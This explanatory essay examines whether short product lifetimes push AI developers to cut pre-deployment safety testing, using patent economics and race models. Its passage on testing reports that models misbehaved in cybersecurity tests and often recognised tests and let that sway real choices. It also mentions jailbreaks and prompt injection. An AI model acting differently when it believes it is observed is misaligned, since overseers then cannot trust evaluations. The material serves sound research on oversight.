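# Short appropriability windows and the incentive to shorten pre-deployment safety testing

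## What appropriability windows and pre-deployment testing are

In economics, *appropriability* is the degree to which an innovator captures the value its innovation creates. The *appropriability window* is the period before rivals compete away a product's returns. Patents, secrecy or a technical lead can prolong the window. In artificial intelligence, the product is usually a model version, meaning one set of trained weights (the numbers a system learns in training) sold under one name, with abilities fixed at release. Before releasing a version, leading developers carry out pre-deployment safety testing to check for dangerous abilities, misbehavior and weak safeguards.

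A common worry about AI is that developers cut testing because a new model earns high returns only briefly and testing delays the start of sales. Each step in this argument depends on facts that could easily be different.

Returns on a version are brief only if rivals match or beat it soon after its release and its customers then leave or pay less. A developer whose customers move from each version to its next loses little when one goes out of date.

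Testing delays sales only if it holds up the release of a finished model. Tests that run during training or alongside other launch preparations don't delay sales. For a short appropriability window to give a developer reason to shorten testing, the delay must also eliminate sales rather than just postpone them. That depends on whether the window starts before the product is on sale.

The conclusion that developers will cut testing depends on three further assumptions. The developer must be free to decide how long it tests. It must care more about the sales it loses in a week than about the harm a week of testing might prevent, such as a lawsuit, a scandal or the release of a model that should not have been released. And cutting tests must be a better response to a short window than the alternatives, such as not building the product.

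### How firms protect their returns

A firm needs enough of the return from research to make it worth paying for, but consumers gain most when competitors can imitate the result and improve on it. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) start from this tension in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*. A patent is the legal compromise, giving the inventor a monopoly for a fixed term in exchange for publishing how the invention works. Drug makers also have regulatory exclusivity, under which a regulator refuses to approve copies of a drug for a set number of years, regardless of the drug's patent status.

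The other means need no grant from the state. A firm can keep its methods secret. It can use its lead time, the head start from being first, and cut its costs through experience before others have any (economists call this moving down the learning curve). It can win buyers through sales and service, or lock customers in by making it expensive or inconvenient to leave. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj point out in *Old Moats for New Models* that Google's search engine and Amazon's store ran on technology that competitors understood well. The companies kept their customers through better execution, constant improvement and network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it.

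To learn which protections work in practice, Levin and colleagues surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. The managers rated each means on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Their average ratings were:

| Means of protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Patents to prevent copying | 4.33 | 3.52 |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 |
| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 |
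| Moving down the learning curve | 5.09 | 5.02 |
| Sales or service efforts | 5.59 | 4.55 |

The drug industry is far from this average. Its managers gave product patents 6.5, compared with 4.5 in semiconductors, 3.6 in communications equipment and 3.4 in computers. Among the eighteen industries with ten or more responses, drugs were the only one in which most managers rated product patents above any other means of protection. Levin and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a molecule is easy to identify. A court can tell whether two pills contain the same compound much more easily than whether parts of two complex machines do the same work in the same way. They estimate that patents raised the cost of copying a new drug by 40% of the innovator's research cost, compared with 7 to 15% for major electronics products.

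The managers also estimated how long it takes to copy a typical unpatented product, and the median answer was a year or less in 85 of 129 industries. Copying time had almost no correlation with how well lead time protected returns, so it shouldn't be read as the length of the window. A firm can keep profiting from its head start after a copy appears.

These are opinions about an industry's typical experience, not measurements, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. The sample also left out firms without publicly traded securities, for which patents may matter more. Later evidence still supports the special position of drugs. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh asked research managers similar questions in the Carnegie survey, published in 2000. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) cites both surveys as evidence that patents play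 a key role in motivating drug research. Mezzanotti and Simcoe later used US Census data from 2008 to 2015, which cover small firms and services as well as large manufacturers. Firms still ranked trade secrets above patents, and patents were still unusually important in the life sciences. About 95 percent of US firms called patents unimportant, but that figure can mislead because fewer than 2 percent of firms patent, and those firms account for over 90 percent of the country's research spending.

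AI developers are at the opposite end of the range from drug makers. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) argued that patents do little to protect large AI models from imitation. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a freely available paper in 2017. Much AI research may be too abstract to patent, and patent offices work slowly compared with the field. Developers instead rely on private weights, undisclosed training data and practical know-how that people learn by working beside those who have it. This protection weakens as staff change employers. Azoulay and colleagues therefore consider the other things a competitor would need more important, including computing infrastructure, non-public data, and safety and governance procedures. If they are right about safety and governance procedures, the ability to test a model well is partly a commercial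 asset, so testing is not purely a cost.

They forecast that a few companies would dominate the market. That is compatible with short windows for each model, because a company can hold its position for a decade by replacing its product every few months.

### Copies and better products

A window can close through imitation, when a copy takes the product's sales, or through obsolescence, when a better product takes them. Patents and secrecy work mainly against imitation and don't prevent a rival from inventing something better.

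Lichtenberg and Philipson (2002), in *The Dual Effects of Intellectual Property Regulations*, tried to compare the two in the US drug market. Generic drugs, the imitators, usually have to wait for the patent to expire, while new brand-name drugs for the same disease can arrive at any time. They estimated that these newer drugs cost the original innovator at least as much as generics do, and possibly far more. Fewer than half of the drugs faced generic competition when their patents expired, perhaps because some were no longer worth copying by then. Three drug companies helped fund the work, and drug companies have an interest in showing that they face competition even under patent.

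The argument's arithmetic does not depend on that estimate. Suppose a firm discounts future money at 5 percent a year and newer products erode its profits by 15 percent a year. Each year's profit is then worth about 0.95 × 0.85, or 81 percent, of the previous year's. Under those assumptions, a 17-year patent is worth 97 percent as much as one that never expires, even if profits fall to zero on the day it ends. Extending the term from 17 to 20 years adds only a percent or two. When products become obsolete quickly, a patent's legal term is a poor guide to how long its returns last.

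O'Donoghue, Scotchmer and Thisse (1998), in *Patent Breadth, Patent Life, and the Pace of Technological Progress*, apply the same idea to patents. They treat a patent's life as ending when the patent expires or when a non-infringing product displaces the patented product, whichever happens first. They also distinguish protection against copies from protection against improved products, which a sufficiently broad patent can provide.

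In AI, a rival can imitate part of a model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, or it can release a stronger model of its own. Pre-deployment testing delays distillation by outside companies, which normally can't start until the model is on sale, but it doesn't delay a competitor's work on a better model.

### What testing an AI model involves

Developers describe their tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers a single model, released as Claude Fable 5.1 with stricter safeguards and as Claude Mythos 5.1 with looser ones. Several of the tests concern misuse. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the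 rare experts needed to make a novel one. Other tests measured how well the model finds and exploits software flaws, and whether it could speed up AI research.

Other tests cover what the model might do unprompted. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk here from very low to low after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Staff also test the safeguards, mainly the classifiers that block dangerous requests. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the classifiers, and count how often the classifiers block harmless requests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for the next version, which also covers influence campaigns and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read.

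Much of this work is automated. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic audits behavior: an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each test transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35 percent of those for Mythos 5.1, the scores indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this changes the model's behavior. If the effect is large, a developer could learn less than it hopes from another week of the same tests, and a developer in a hurry would have less reason to run them.

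Developers do most of the testing themselves and invite outsiders to do some of it. METR, an independent evaluator, tested Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. Developers grant this access voluntarily. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, as saying that evaluators "have to stay on [the companies'] good side".

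It is hard to establish how much of the testing takes calendar time and how much needs only computing power. A developer can often finish large automated test runs sooner by paying for more machines. Extra machines don't help as much with work that people have to do, such as designing new tests when models outgrow the old ones and examining odd results. When the evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, it concluded that it would need to bid against foreign governments for unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Some delays come mostly from limited access to the model. Outside evaluators often share one connection with a cap on use, so they wait days for a job that needs only computing power. A developer could shorten that wait by raising the cap. All of this comes from a handful of interviews by Axios, which are thin support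 for any general estimate.

Some testing can happen well before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review process before the company's own staff use a model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues for outside testing during training because, he says, a misaligned model can do harm before it is released to the public. Earlier testing would also reduce the commercial pressure, since it need not delay a launch.

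### Three responses to a short window

A company facing a short window can invest less. For example, it could shelve a compound that might prevent lung cancer because most of the patent would expire before a trial ended, and not spend the money on anything else. Economists have studied this response the most, and even here the evidence is mixed. Across the industries that Levin and colleagues surveyed, better protection was associated with faster innovation but had no clear relationship with research spending. They suggest that strong protection may discourage research aimed at copying while encouraging original research. Budish and colleagues likewise note that earlier studies had found little evidence that stronger patents lead to more research.

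A company can instead choose quicker projects. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials with results published in 2011. A private company funded a 3-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, and the US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in patients with early, localized cancer. A company that prefers the first kind of project has picked a question that takes less time to answer, and it may still test its drug as thoroughly as the rules demand.

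A company can also test a given product less, which is the response people worry about in AI. A drug company's avoidance of slow trials is not evidence that it tests a given product less. The clearest AI example comes from outside evaluators, who told Axios that they now sometimes get days with a model before release, where they used to get weeks. Their complaint does not establish the cause. Axios attributes the change to the pace of AI development and the soaring cost of computing, and a developer might cut outsiders' time while its own staff test as long as before.

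A developer can also save time by selling a more restricted product. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and caught some harmless requests, which then went to a weaker model.

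## What a week of testing costs under short and long windows

The cost of a week's delay depends on whether it eliminates sales or only postpones them. Economists have studied this most carefully for drugs, whose patents usually start running years before the drugs go on sale.

### How a patent clock favors quick projects

Budish and colleagues divide research into two stages. Invention ends when the firm has something it can patent, such as a new compound. Commercialization covers everything from there to the first sale, which for a drug mostly means clinical trials. The time this takes is the commercialization lag. In their model, a firm with an invention decides whether to pay for commercialization. The decision depends on these quantities (L and T replace longer symbols in the original):

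| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | Commercialization lag, in years from invention |
| T | Patent term, in years from filing |
| c | Cost of commercialization, paid at the start |
| p | Chance that the effort produces something the firm can sell |
| π | Yearly profit while the patent lasts and nothing better has appeared |
| v | Yearly value to society if the product sells at cost |
| r | Discount rate |
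| γ | Chance that the product does not become obsolete in a given year |
| δ | γ / (1 + r), society's discount factor, which allows for obsolescence |
| η | The firm's patience: 1 if it is as patient as society, less than 1 if it is not |

Drug companies almost always patent a compound before its trials begin, because a rival might otherwise file first or a leak might invalidate the claim. The patent then expires T years after invention, however long the trials take. The model assumes that generic copies reduce the firm's profit to zero from then on.

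Effective monopoly life, or EML, is the expected, discounted number of years in which the firm can sell the product without imitators:

EML = p × [(ηδ)^L + (ηδ)^(L+1) + … + (ηδ)^(T−1)] = p × [(ηδ)^L − (ηδ)^T] / (1 − ηδ)

Each term in the sum is one year of protected sales, reduced for the wait and for the chance that a better product has arrived by then. If the trials last as long as the patent, the sum has no terms and EML is zero. Effective total life, or ETL, counts every year in which the product is useful, with or without a patent, at society's discount factor:

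ETL = p × δ^L / (1 − δ)

The firm invests if EML × π is at least c. A planner who counted everyone's benefit would invest if ETL × v were at least c. Because EML can't exceed ETL and π can't exceed v, the firm rejects some projects that the planner would accept, but never accepts one the planner would reject.

A longer lag lowers both measures, since society also prefers to have a drug sooner. But it lowers EML faster. For a firm as patient as society (η = 1), the ratio is simple:

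EML / ETL = 1 − δ^(T − L)

Suppose δ is 0.9, the patent lasts 20 years, and the lag is either 3 or 18 years, the lengths of the two prostate cancer trials mentioned earlier. The firm's monopoly covers 83 percent of the drug's discounted useful life with the 3-year lag and 19 percent with the 18-year lag. Moving from the shorter lag to the longer one divides the drug's total discounted life by about 5 and the part under monopoly by about 21.

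This biases firms' choice of projects, on top of a general shortage of investment. Budish and colleagues give the example of a vaccine for 20-year-old men that prevents prostate cancer, a disease that mostly occurs after 50. The vaccine could be worth a great deal to society but have an effective monopoly life (EML) of zero. A drug that gives late-stage patients two more months is worth less, but its trials are short, so its maker keeps most of the patent term.

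Now suppose the patent runs for a fixed number of years from the first sale. T − L is then the same for every drug, and the ratio no longer depends on the lag. A patent that never expired would have the same effect. This is the first part of their Proposition 2, and it holds only if firms are as patient as society. If firms are less patient, starting the clock at first sale still removes the part of the bias that comes from the patent term (Proposition 5), but the bias from impatience remains. If η is 0.95, the ratio for an 18-year project is only 46 percent of the ratio for a 3-year project.

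In the model, obsolescence differs from patent expiry. The risk that a better product will appear also begins at invention, but it lowers EML and ETL at the same rate, so it creates no bias. The planner would hurry too, because a drug that arrives after a better one does little good. Likewise, an AI developer's fear that rivals will soon surpass its model doesn't by itself show that it tests less than society would want. For its testing to fall short, some of the harm from a bad release has to fall on other people, or some of the revenue has to come from customers whom rivals already served well. Budish and colleagues leave the second possibility out of their model.

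The model also takes the lag as given. The firm can accept or reject a three-year trial but can't shorten it to two years. The model therefore covers investing less and choosing quicker projects, but not testing a given product less.

### Calendar clocks and launch clocks

A model can cover that third response only if it lets the firm choose its release date. The illustration below, which is new and not part of the published model, does this for one firm whose rivals don't react to it.

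If a finished product went on sale today, it would initially earn R a week, net of the cost of serving customers. Competition would erode these earnings at a rate k, so after t weeks the product would earn R × e^(−kt) a week. With a discount rate of r, releasing it today is worth R / (k + r).

On a calendar clock, erosion starts today whether or not the product is on sale. A delay of D weeks eliminates the first D weeks of sales without changing later sales, so the product is worth R × e^(−(k + r)D) / (k + r). A short delay costs R per week, which is a share k + r of the product's value.

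On a launch clock, revenue starts to erode at release. Delaying release by D weeks postpones every sale by D weeks but loses none, so the product is worth R × e^(−rD) / (k + r). Each week of delay costs the firm only a share r of that value, which is the interest on the postponed money.

For AI, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate that the revenue share of a frontier version (one of the most capable on sale at its release) halves within about 12 weeks on a marketplace where software developers buy access to models. That makes k about 5.8 percent a week. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a four-week delay changes a product's value as follows:

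| Product | Calendar clock | Launch clock |
|---|---|---|
| AI version, revenue halves every 12 weeks | −21% | −0.8% |
| The same version in a growing market | −12% to −15% | +7% to +11% |
| Drug with 12 years of patent left | −1.1% | −0.8% |

Without discounting, the drug's loss on a calendar clock is 0.6 percent, or four weeks out of twelve years. The choice of clock barely matters for the drug, but it changes the AI version's loss by a factor of more than 25. The discount rate matters much less than the clock. Even a developer so short of cash that it discounts at 50 percent a year would lose under 4 percent on a launch clock.

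The second row accounts for market growth, because the 12-week figure describes only a version's share of the market. Zhang and colleagues consider growth of 1 to 1.5 log points a year, which multiplies revenue by 2.7 to 4.5 and is close to the recent growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. Growth offsets part of the erosion, so the first four weeks make up a smaller part of total sales.

Zhang and colleagues also value a version from the measured path of its share, without assuming a constant rate of erosion. At the same discount rate, they find it is worth 0.40 years of its early revenue in a market that doesn't grow. If the market grows by 1 or 1.5 log points, the version is worth 0.53 or 0.65 years. Four weeks of early revenue are about 19, 15 and 12 percent of these three values, close to the simple formula's results. The marketplace grew by about 2.5 log points over a typical version's first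 year. At that rate, a version is worth 1.20 years of early revenue, and four weeks cost only about 6 percent of that value.

Most of an AI version's erosion probably runs on a calendar clock, because rivals keep improving their models while a finished one waits. Zhang and colleagues define depreciation this way, with a version's relative ability falling from the date its developer freezes it. The launch-clock gain in the table also suggests this. If a version's lead lasted equally long whenever it came out, a developer in a fast-growing market would profit by holding finished models back for as long as the growth lasted.

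Their data can't settle the matter, because they measure decline from a few weeks after a version first appears on the marketplace and don't cover finished models awaiting release. Some erosion does depend on release, such as that caused by competition from distilled models. If half the erosion started at release, a four-week delay in a market without growth would cost about 12 percent instead of 21.

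### A shorter window doesn't make a week more expensive

These percentages can rise either because a week of delay costs more or because the product is worth less, so a high percentage does not by itself mean that a short window gives a developer a strong reason to hurry. The next table shows the effect of a one-week delay on products that all earn $10 million a week at release but whose revenue erodes at different rates. The discount rate is again 10 percent a year.

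| Time for revenue to halve | Value if released today | Cost of a week, calendar clock | Share of value | Cost of a week, launch clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | $168 million | $9.7 million | 5.8% | $0.3 million |
| 1 year | $656 million | $9.9 million | 1.5% | $1.3 million |
| 5 years | $2,179 million | $10.0 million | 0.5% | $4.2 million |

On a calendar clock, a week's delay costs about a week's revenue, however long the window is. With a shorter window, that week is a larger share of the product's total revenue only because the rest of the product's life is worth less. The formula for EML has the same property, because adding a year to the lag removes the first term of the sum, and the size of that term doesn't depend on when the patent expires. On a launch clock, delay costs less when the window is shorter, because the firm has less revenue to postpone.

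A firm deciding whether to test for another week compares the expected savings with the revenue it would lose by waiting. Ignoring discounting, suppose testing initially saves the firm $20 million a week in expected lawsuits, scandals and repairs, and this benefit halves with every four weeks of testing. If revenue would hold steady at $10 million a week, the firm tests for four weeks, when another week would save only as much as it costs. If revenue starts at the same level but halves every 12 weeks, whether or not the product has been released, the firm tests for six weeks. With everything else equal, the shorter window leads to more testing because the weekly revenue lost by waiting has fallen to $7.1 million by week six.

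For a single firm, a short window reduces testing if it concentrates revenue in fewer weeks, lowers the firm's benefit from testing, or leaves too little revenue to cover a fixed cost of testing.

### Revenue packed into fewer weeks

The product whose revenue starts at $10 million a week and halves every 12 weeks earns about $173 million in all. If it earned the same total with revenue halving once a year, it would start at only $2.3 million a week. With the same benefits from testing as before, the firm would test the slower product for about 13 weeks and the faster one for six, so in this case the familiar worry that short windows reduce testing is right.

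One good reason to expect short-lived AI versions to earn a lot per week is that firms won't build a product unless they expect to recover its cost, and a shorter window means recovering it sooner. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a version with a 60 percent margin must reach annual revenue of roughly three times its development cost within a month of launch. For training runs costing $100 million to $1 billion, that is about $300 million to $3 billion a year, or $6 million to $58 million a week. Leading developers can accept somewhat less, because they release several versions from one base model and apply what they learn to the next.

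When customers switch easily to better models, a new version gets large early sales but loses share quickly once a better one appears. In the demand model that Zhang and colleagues estimate, an advantage of one standard deviation in measured ability multiplies a version's market share by about fifteen. The marketplace they study attracts customers who want to be able to switch, so the effect is probably weaker among large companies with long contracts.

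A week's delay can lose similar amounts of money for a drug and an AI version, but very different shares of their value. Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2025), in *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development*, estimate that each day of delay loses about $800,000 in sales, or $5.6 million a week. That weekly figure is close to the low end of what an AI version needs to earn. But a week accounts for about 0.3 percent of the value of a drug with 12 years of patent left, and almost 6 percent of the value of an AI version in a market without growth.

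The drug figure is rough. *New Estimates on the Cost of a Delay Day in Drug Development*, an earlier article by the same team (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2024), gave about $500,000 a day, also from 645 drugs launched since 2000. Both estimates are well below the $4 million to $5 million a day that the industry had quoted since the 1990s, which came from dividing a blockbuster's expected annual sales by 365. All these figures treat the missed sales as lost, as they would be if protection ended on a fixed date. If a drug's 12 years of protection started at approval, most of the sales would be delayed rather than lost, and at a 10 percent discount rate the delay would cost about 70 percent as much.

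R overstates the cost of waiting for an established AI developer. The developer's previous version is usually still on sale, and some customers who would have bought the new version keep paying for the old one, so the developer loses only the difference in revenue. If the old version would bring in $6 million of the $10 million, a week's delay costs $4 million. A developer with nothing else to sell loses the full amount, so the pressure to cut testing should be strongest on new entrants and on developers that have fallen behind.

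### Benefits that shrink with time on sale

A flaw that harms a few customers every week does less damage in a product that people use for three months than in one they use for ten years, so finding it before release is worth less to the firm. Suppose the benefit of testing is proportional to total sales, and testing initially saves $20 million a week for a product whose revenue halves every year. If the same product's revenue halved every 12 weeks instead, its total sales would be less than a quarter as large, and testing would initially save only about $4.6 million a week. If a week's delay costs $10 million in either case, the firm tests the longer-lived product for about four weeks and releases the shorter-lived one immediately.

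The same logic applies to work that makes a product better as well as safer. In *Speed-to-Market and New Product Performance Trade-offs*, Bayus models a firm deciding whether to speed up development to catch a competitor that has just launched. The firm does best to rush out a weaker product when the window is relatively short, the competitor is weak and development is expensive. A likely reason is that a better product earns its extra sales only while it is on the market. Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho (1996) also treat performance and time to market as a tradeoff in *New Product Development*. Performance differs from safety, though, because customers notice when a product performs poorly but may never notice that it is dangerous.

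Whether this condition holds for AI depends on the kind of harm. It holds for everyday errors, such as bad advice or faulty code, which accumulate with use. It doesn't hold for a release that lets someone make a weapon, since that person may need the model only once. It also doesn't hold for open-weight models, which people can keep running after the developer has stopped earning from them. Even ordinary models stay in use after the period of high returns ends. Developers keep serving a version for a median of 16 months, according to Zhang and colleagues, long after it has lost most of its market share.

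A scandal would also damage the developer's later versions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in ability, which carries over from one version to the next, fades at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, while a single version's revenue share fades at 3.2. The lead therefore lasts about five times as long as the revenue share, so a developer has more to protect if it expects to stay in business than if it expects to run out of money.

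### The fixed cost of testing

Some testing costs the same however long the product sells. A $500,000 test hardly matters for a version whose revenue starts at $10 million a week and halves every 12 weeks. If revenue starts at $100,000 a week instead, the same test would take half of the version's lifetime profit, assuming a 60 percent profit margin. If its revenue halved only once a year, the test would take about an eighth. A shorter window can therefore make full testing unaffordable for a small developer or a minor version, even if the delay costs nothing.

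For drugs, delay usually costs more than the testing itself. Smith and colleagues estimate the direct cost of a mid- or late-stage trial at about $40,000 a day, a twentieth of their higher estimate for lost sales. No comparable breakdown exists for AI developers, so it is unclear how often the direct cost of testing determines whether a version is worth releasing.

A firm that can't cover the fixed cost doesn't have to cut the tests. It can drop the version, or it can release less often. Zhang and colleagues model the second option by giving each release a fixed cost F, which includes evaluation and safety work. The developer's internal model improves at a rate g while the version on sale stays the same. If the internal model is ahead by a gap Δ, releasing it adds G(Δ) to yearly profit. The developer releases when the gap reaches the point at which

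g × G′(Δ) / r = G(Δ) − rF

The left side is the value that further improvement adds to the release per unit of time the developer waits. The right side is the profit the developer gives up by waiting, minus the interest it saves by paying F later. A higher F increases that saving, so the developer lets the gap grow and makes fewer, larger releases.

In this model, when safety work is more expensive, the developer releases less often but still runs the full round of tests each time. But the developer cannot skip tests, because F is the same for every release. The result also assumes that rivals do not advance while the developer waits.

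## How rivalry changes the decision to release

When a rival can react, a week of testing costs a developer that week's revenue plus whatever it loses by releasing second. That extra cost can lead to preemption, where a firm acts earlier than it otherwise would to get ahead of a rival.

### Racing to be first

Suppose two developers have equally good finished models and face the same figures as the single firm in the earlier example. Testing initially saves $20 million a week, this benefit halves every four weeks, and waiting costs $10 million a week. Without a rival, either developer would test for four weeks and end up $17.7 million better off than if it had released immediately.

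Suppose that whoever releases first also wins customers worth an extra $10 million. If both developers plan to release after four weeks, either can win those customers by releasing a day earlier, and the lost day of testing costs it almost nothing. The other then has a reason to release a day earlier still. The undercutting stops at about six days, when releasing first is worth no more than letting the rival go first and testing for the full four weeks. One developer releases after about six days and the other after four weeks. Both end up $17.7 million better off, because the leader loses as much from testing less as it gains from the extra customers.

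| Extra earnings from releasing first | How long the leader tests |
|---|---|
| None | 4 weeks |
| $1 million | 3 weeks |
| $5 million | 12 days |
| $10 million | 6 days |
| $17.7 million or more | Not at all |

A prize worth one week's revenue therefore cuts the leader's testing by more than three weeks. The example assumes that each developer can see the other preparing to release and can react at once. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analyzed this kind of preemption game in 1985 for firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies preemption to the United States and China. Under standard investment theory, countries should delay when the outcome is very uncertain, yet both are speeding up their AI investment.

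### How a shorter window changes the prize

A shorter window can weaken the race to release, because the first developer earns extra money only while it keeps the extra customers. Suppose those customers bring in $1 million a week. If they stay for 20 weeks, releasing first earns an extra $20 million, and the leader doesn't test at all. If they leave for a new generation of models after five weeks, releasing first earns an extra $5 million, and the leader tests for 12 days.

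A short window can also intensify the race if it is short because customers switch easily, since those customers may also move to whichever model comes out first. If the first release attracts customers worth $4 million a week for those five weeks, the prize is back to $20 million and the leader again skips testing. The marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied has customers like this, but they estimated how much business a better model wins, which may differ from what an equally good model wins by being first.

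### When it pays to come second

When a product is easy to copy, firms may prefer to release second rather than first. Suppose a market is worth $100 million, creating the product costs $60 million and copying it costs $10 million. If copying takes so long that the first firm earns $80 million and the copier $20 million, the first firm makes a profit of $20 million and the copier $10 million, so both would rather be first. If copying is so quick that each earns $50 million, the first firm loses $10 million and the copier makes a profit of $40 million. Each firm then waits for the other, and the product may never appear.

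Going first becomes more profitable than going second when the first firm can expect to earn more than $75 million. Below that, going second is more profitable, although going first still makes money down to $60 million. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro studied this kind of rivalry, where the firm that loses the race can benefit from the winner's invention, in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (1987). Partha Dasgupta's *Patents, Priority and Imitation* (1988) compares races with waiting games.

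Distillation could let rivals quickly copy a newly released AI model, and a developer that expects this gains less from releasing first. But a developer that waits for a rival to release isn't necessarily doing more safety testing, since it may have no finished model to test. If no developer wants to go first, the likely result is less investment.

### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

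A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of roughly s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The leader therefore stays ahead only if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means s can't exceed Δ/e, so a team that is barely ahead must choose a very low safety level to keep its lead.

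If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to the maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Number of teams | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

With more teams, the gap between the best two is usually smaller. Information then raises the danger because the leader usually learns that its lead is small and cuts safety, which outweighs the extra caution of the occasional leader that is far ahead. The effect can reverse if each team already knows its own capability. With two teams, μ (the importance of skill relative to risk-taking) at 1 and e (enmity) at 0.5, also learning the rival's capability lowers the chance of disaster from 56 to 42 percent. In *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams and enmity are most dangerous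 when taking risks matters more than skill. If skill mattered more, with μ at 2, two uninformed teams would choose full safety.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also let firms choose between speed and safety, but both draw on the same scarce resources. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In their model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. That can make sense for a firm if staying out would expose it to much the same danger with no chance of winning.

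### Choosing when to release

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint marked preliminary, comes closest of these papers to modeling a decision about a particular product. Two firms improve their AI models over time, and whichever releases first permanently gets a larger share of the market. Qi works out the case of a 70 percent share, and the other rows below come from the same equation. In one unit of time, an AI model closes 63 percent of the gap between its current quality and the best possible quality.

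| First firm's market share | When it releases | Quality, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 | 91% |
| 60% | 0.72 | 51% |
| 70% | 0.38 | 32% |

Even a small advantage from going first leads to a much earlier release. But Qi assumes that a better model is always safer, so a hurried release is both worse and more dangerous. An AI model can be more dangerous because it is more capable, in which case more development time may add risk unless the developer spends it on safety.

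Two of Qi's other conclusions don't follow from the model. Qi says that both firms release at 0.38, but the equation applies only if the second firm waits until 2.40. A firm that released at the same moment as its rival would earn less than one that waited. Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period would backfire, because firms would declare their models finished sooner and freeze them at a lower quality. But an equal wait for both firms reduces the payoffs from releasing first and second by the same proportion, so neither firm has a reason to finish sooner.

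### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan (2026) separates two reasons for racing in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

Slowing down gives safety research time to catch up, which lowers the risk. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk of catastrophe, by at least

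N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. N multiplies the discount rate because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, the first part is 0.75 percentage points and the second is 7.5. If the labs chose a common pace, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points.

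The racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At a common pace, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance. Removing the prize closes 91 percent of the gap between those two risks. If each lab already counted all the danger from its own research, removing the prize would close only another 39 percent of the original gap. The average of the two estimates is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if the race starts with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

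These percentages come from a scenario, and Gan chose κ to make racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. Much of the prize's importance therefore follows from the speed Gan assumed. The model also fixes safety spending at 5 percent of computing power, so it can describe the speed of development but can't show whether a lab would cut its tests. When Gan raises every lab's safety share to 25 percent, the labs race faster and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent.

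### Whether rivals can see each other slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability improves and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's improves.

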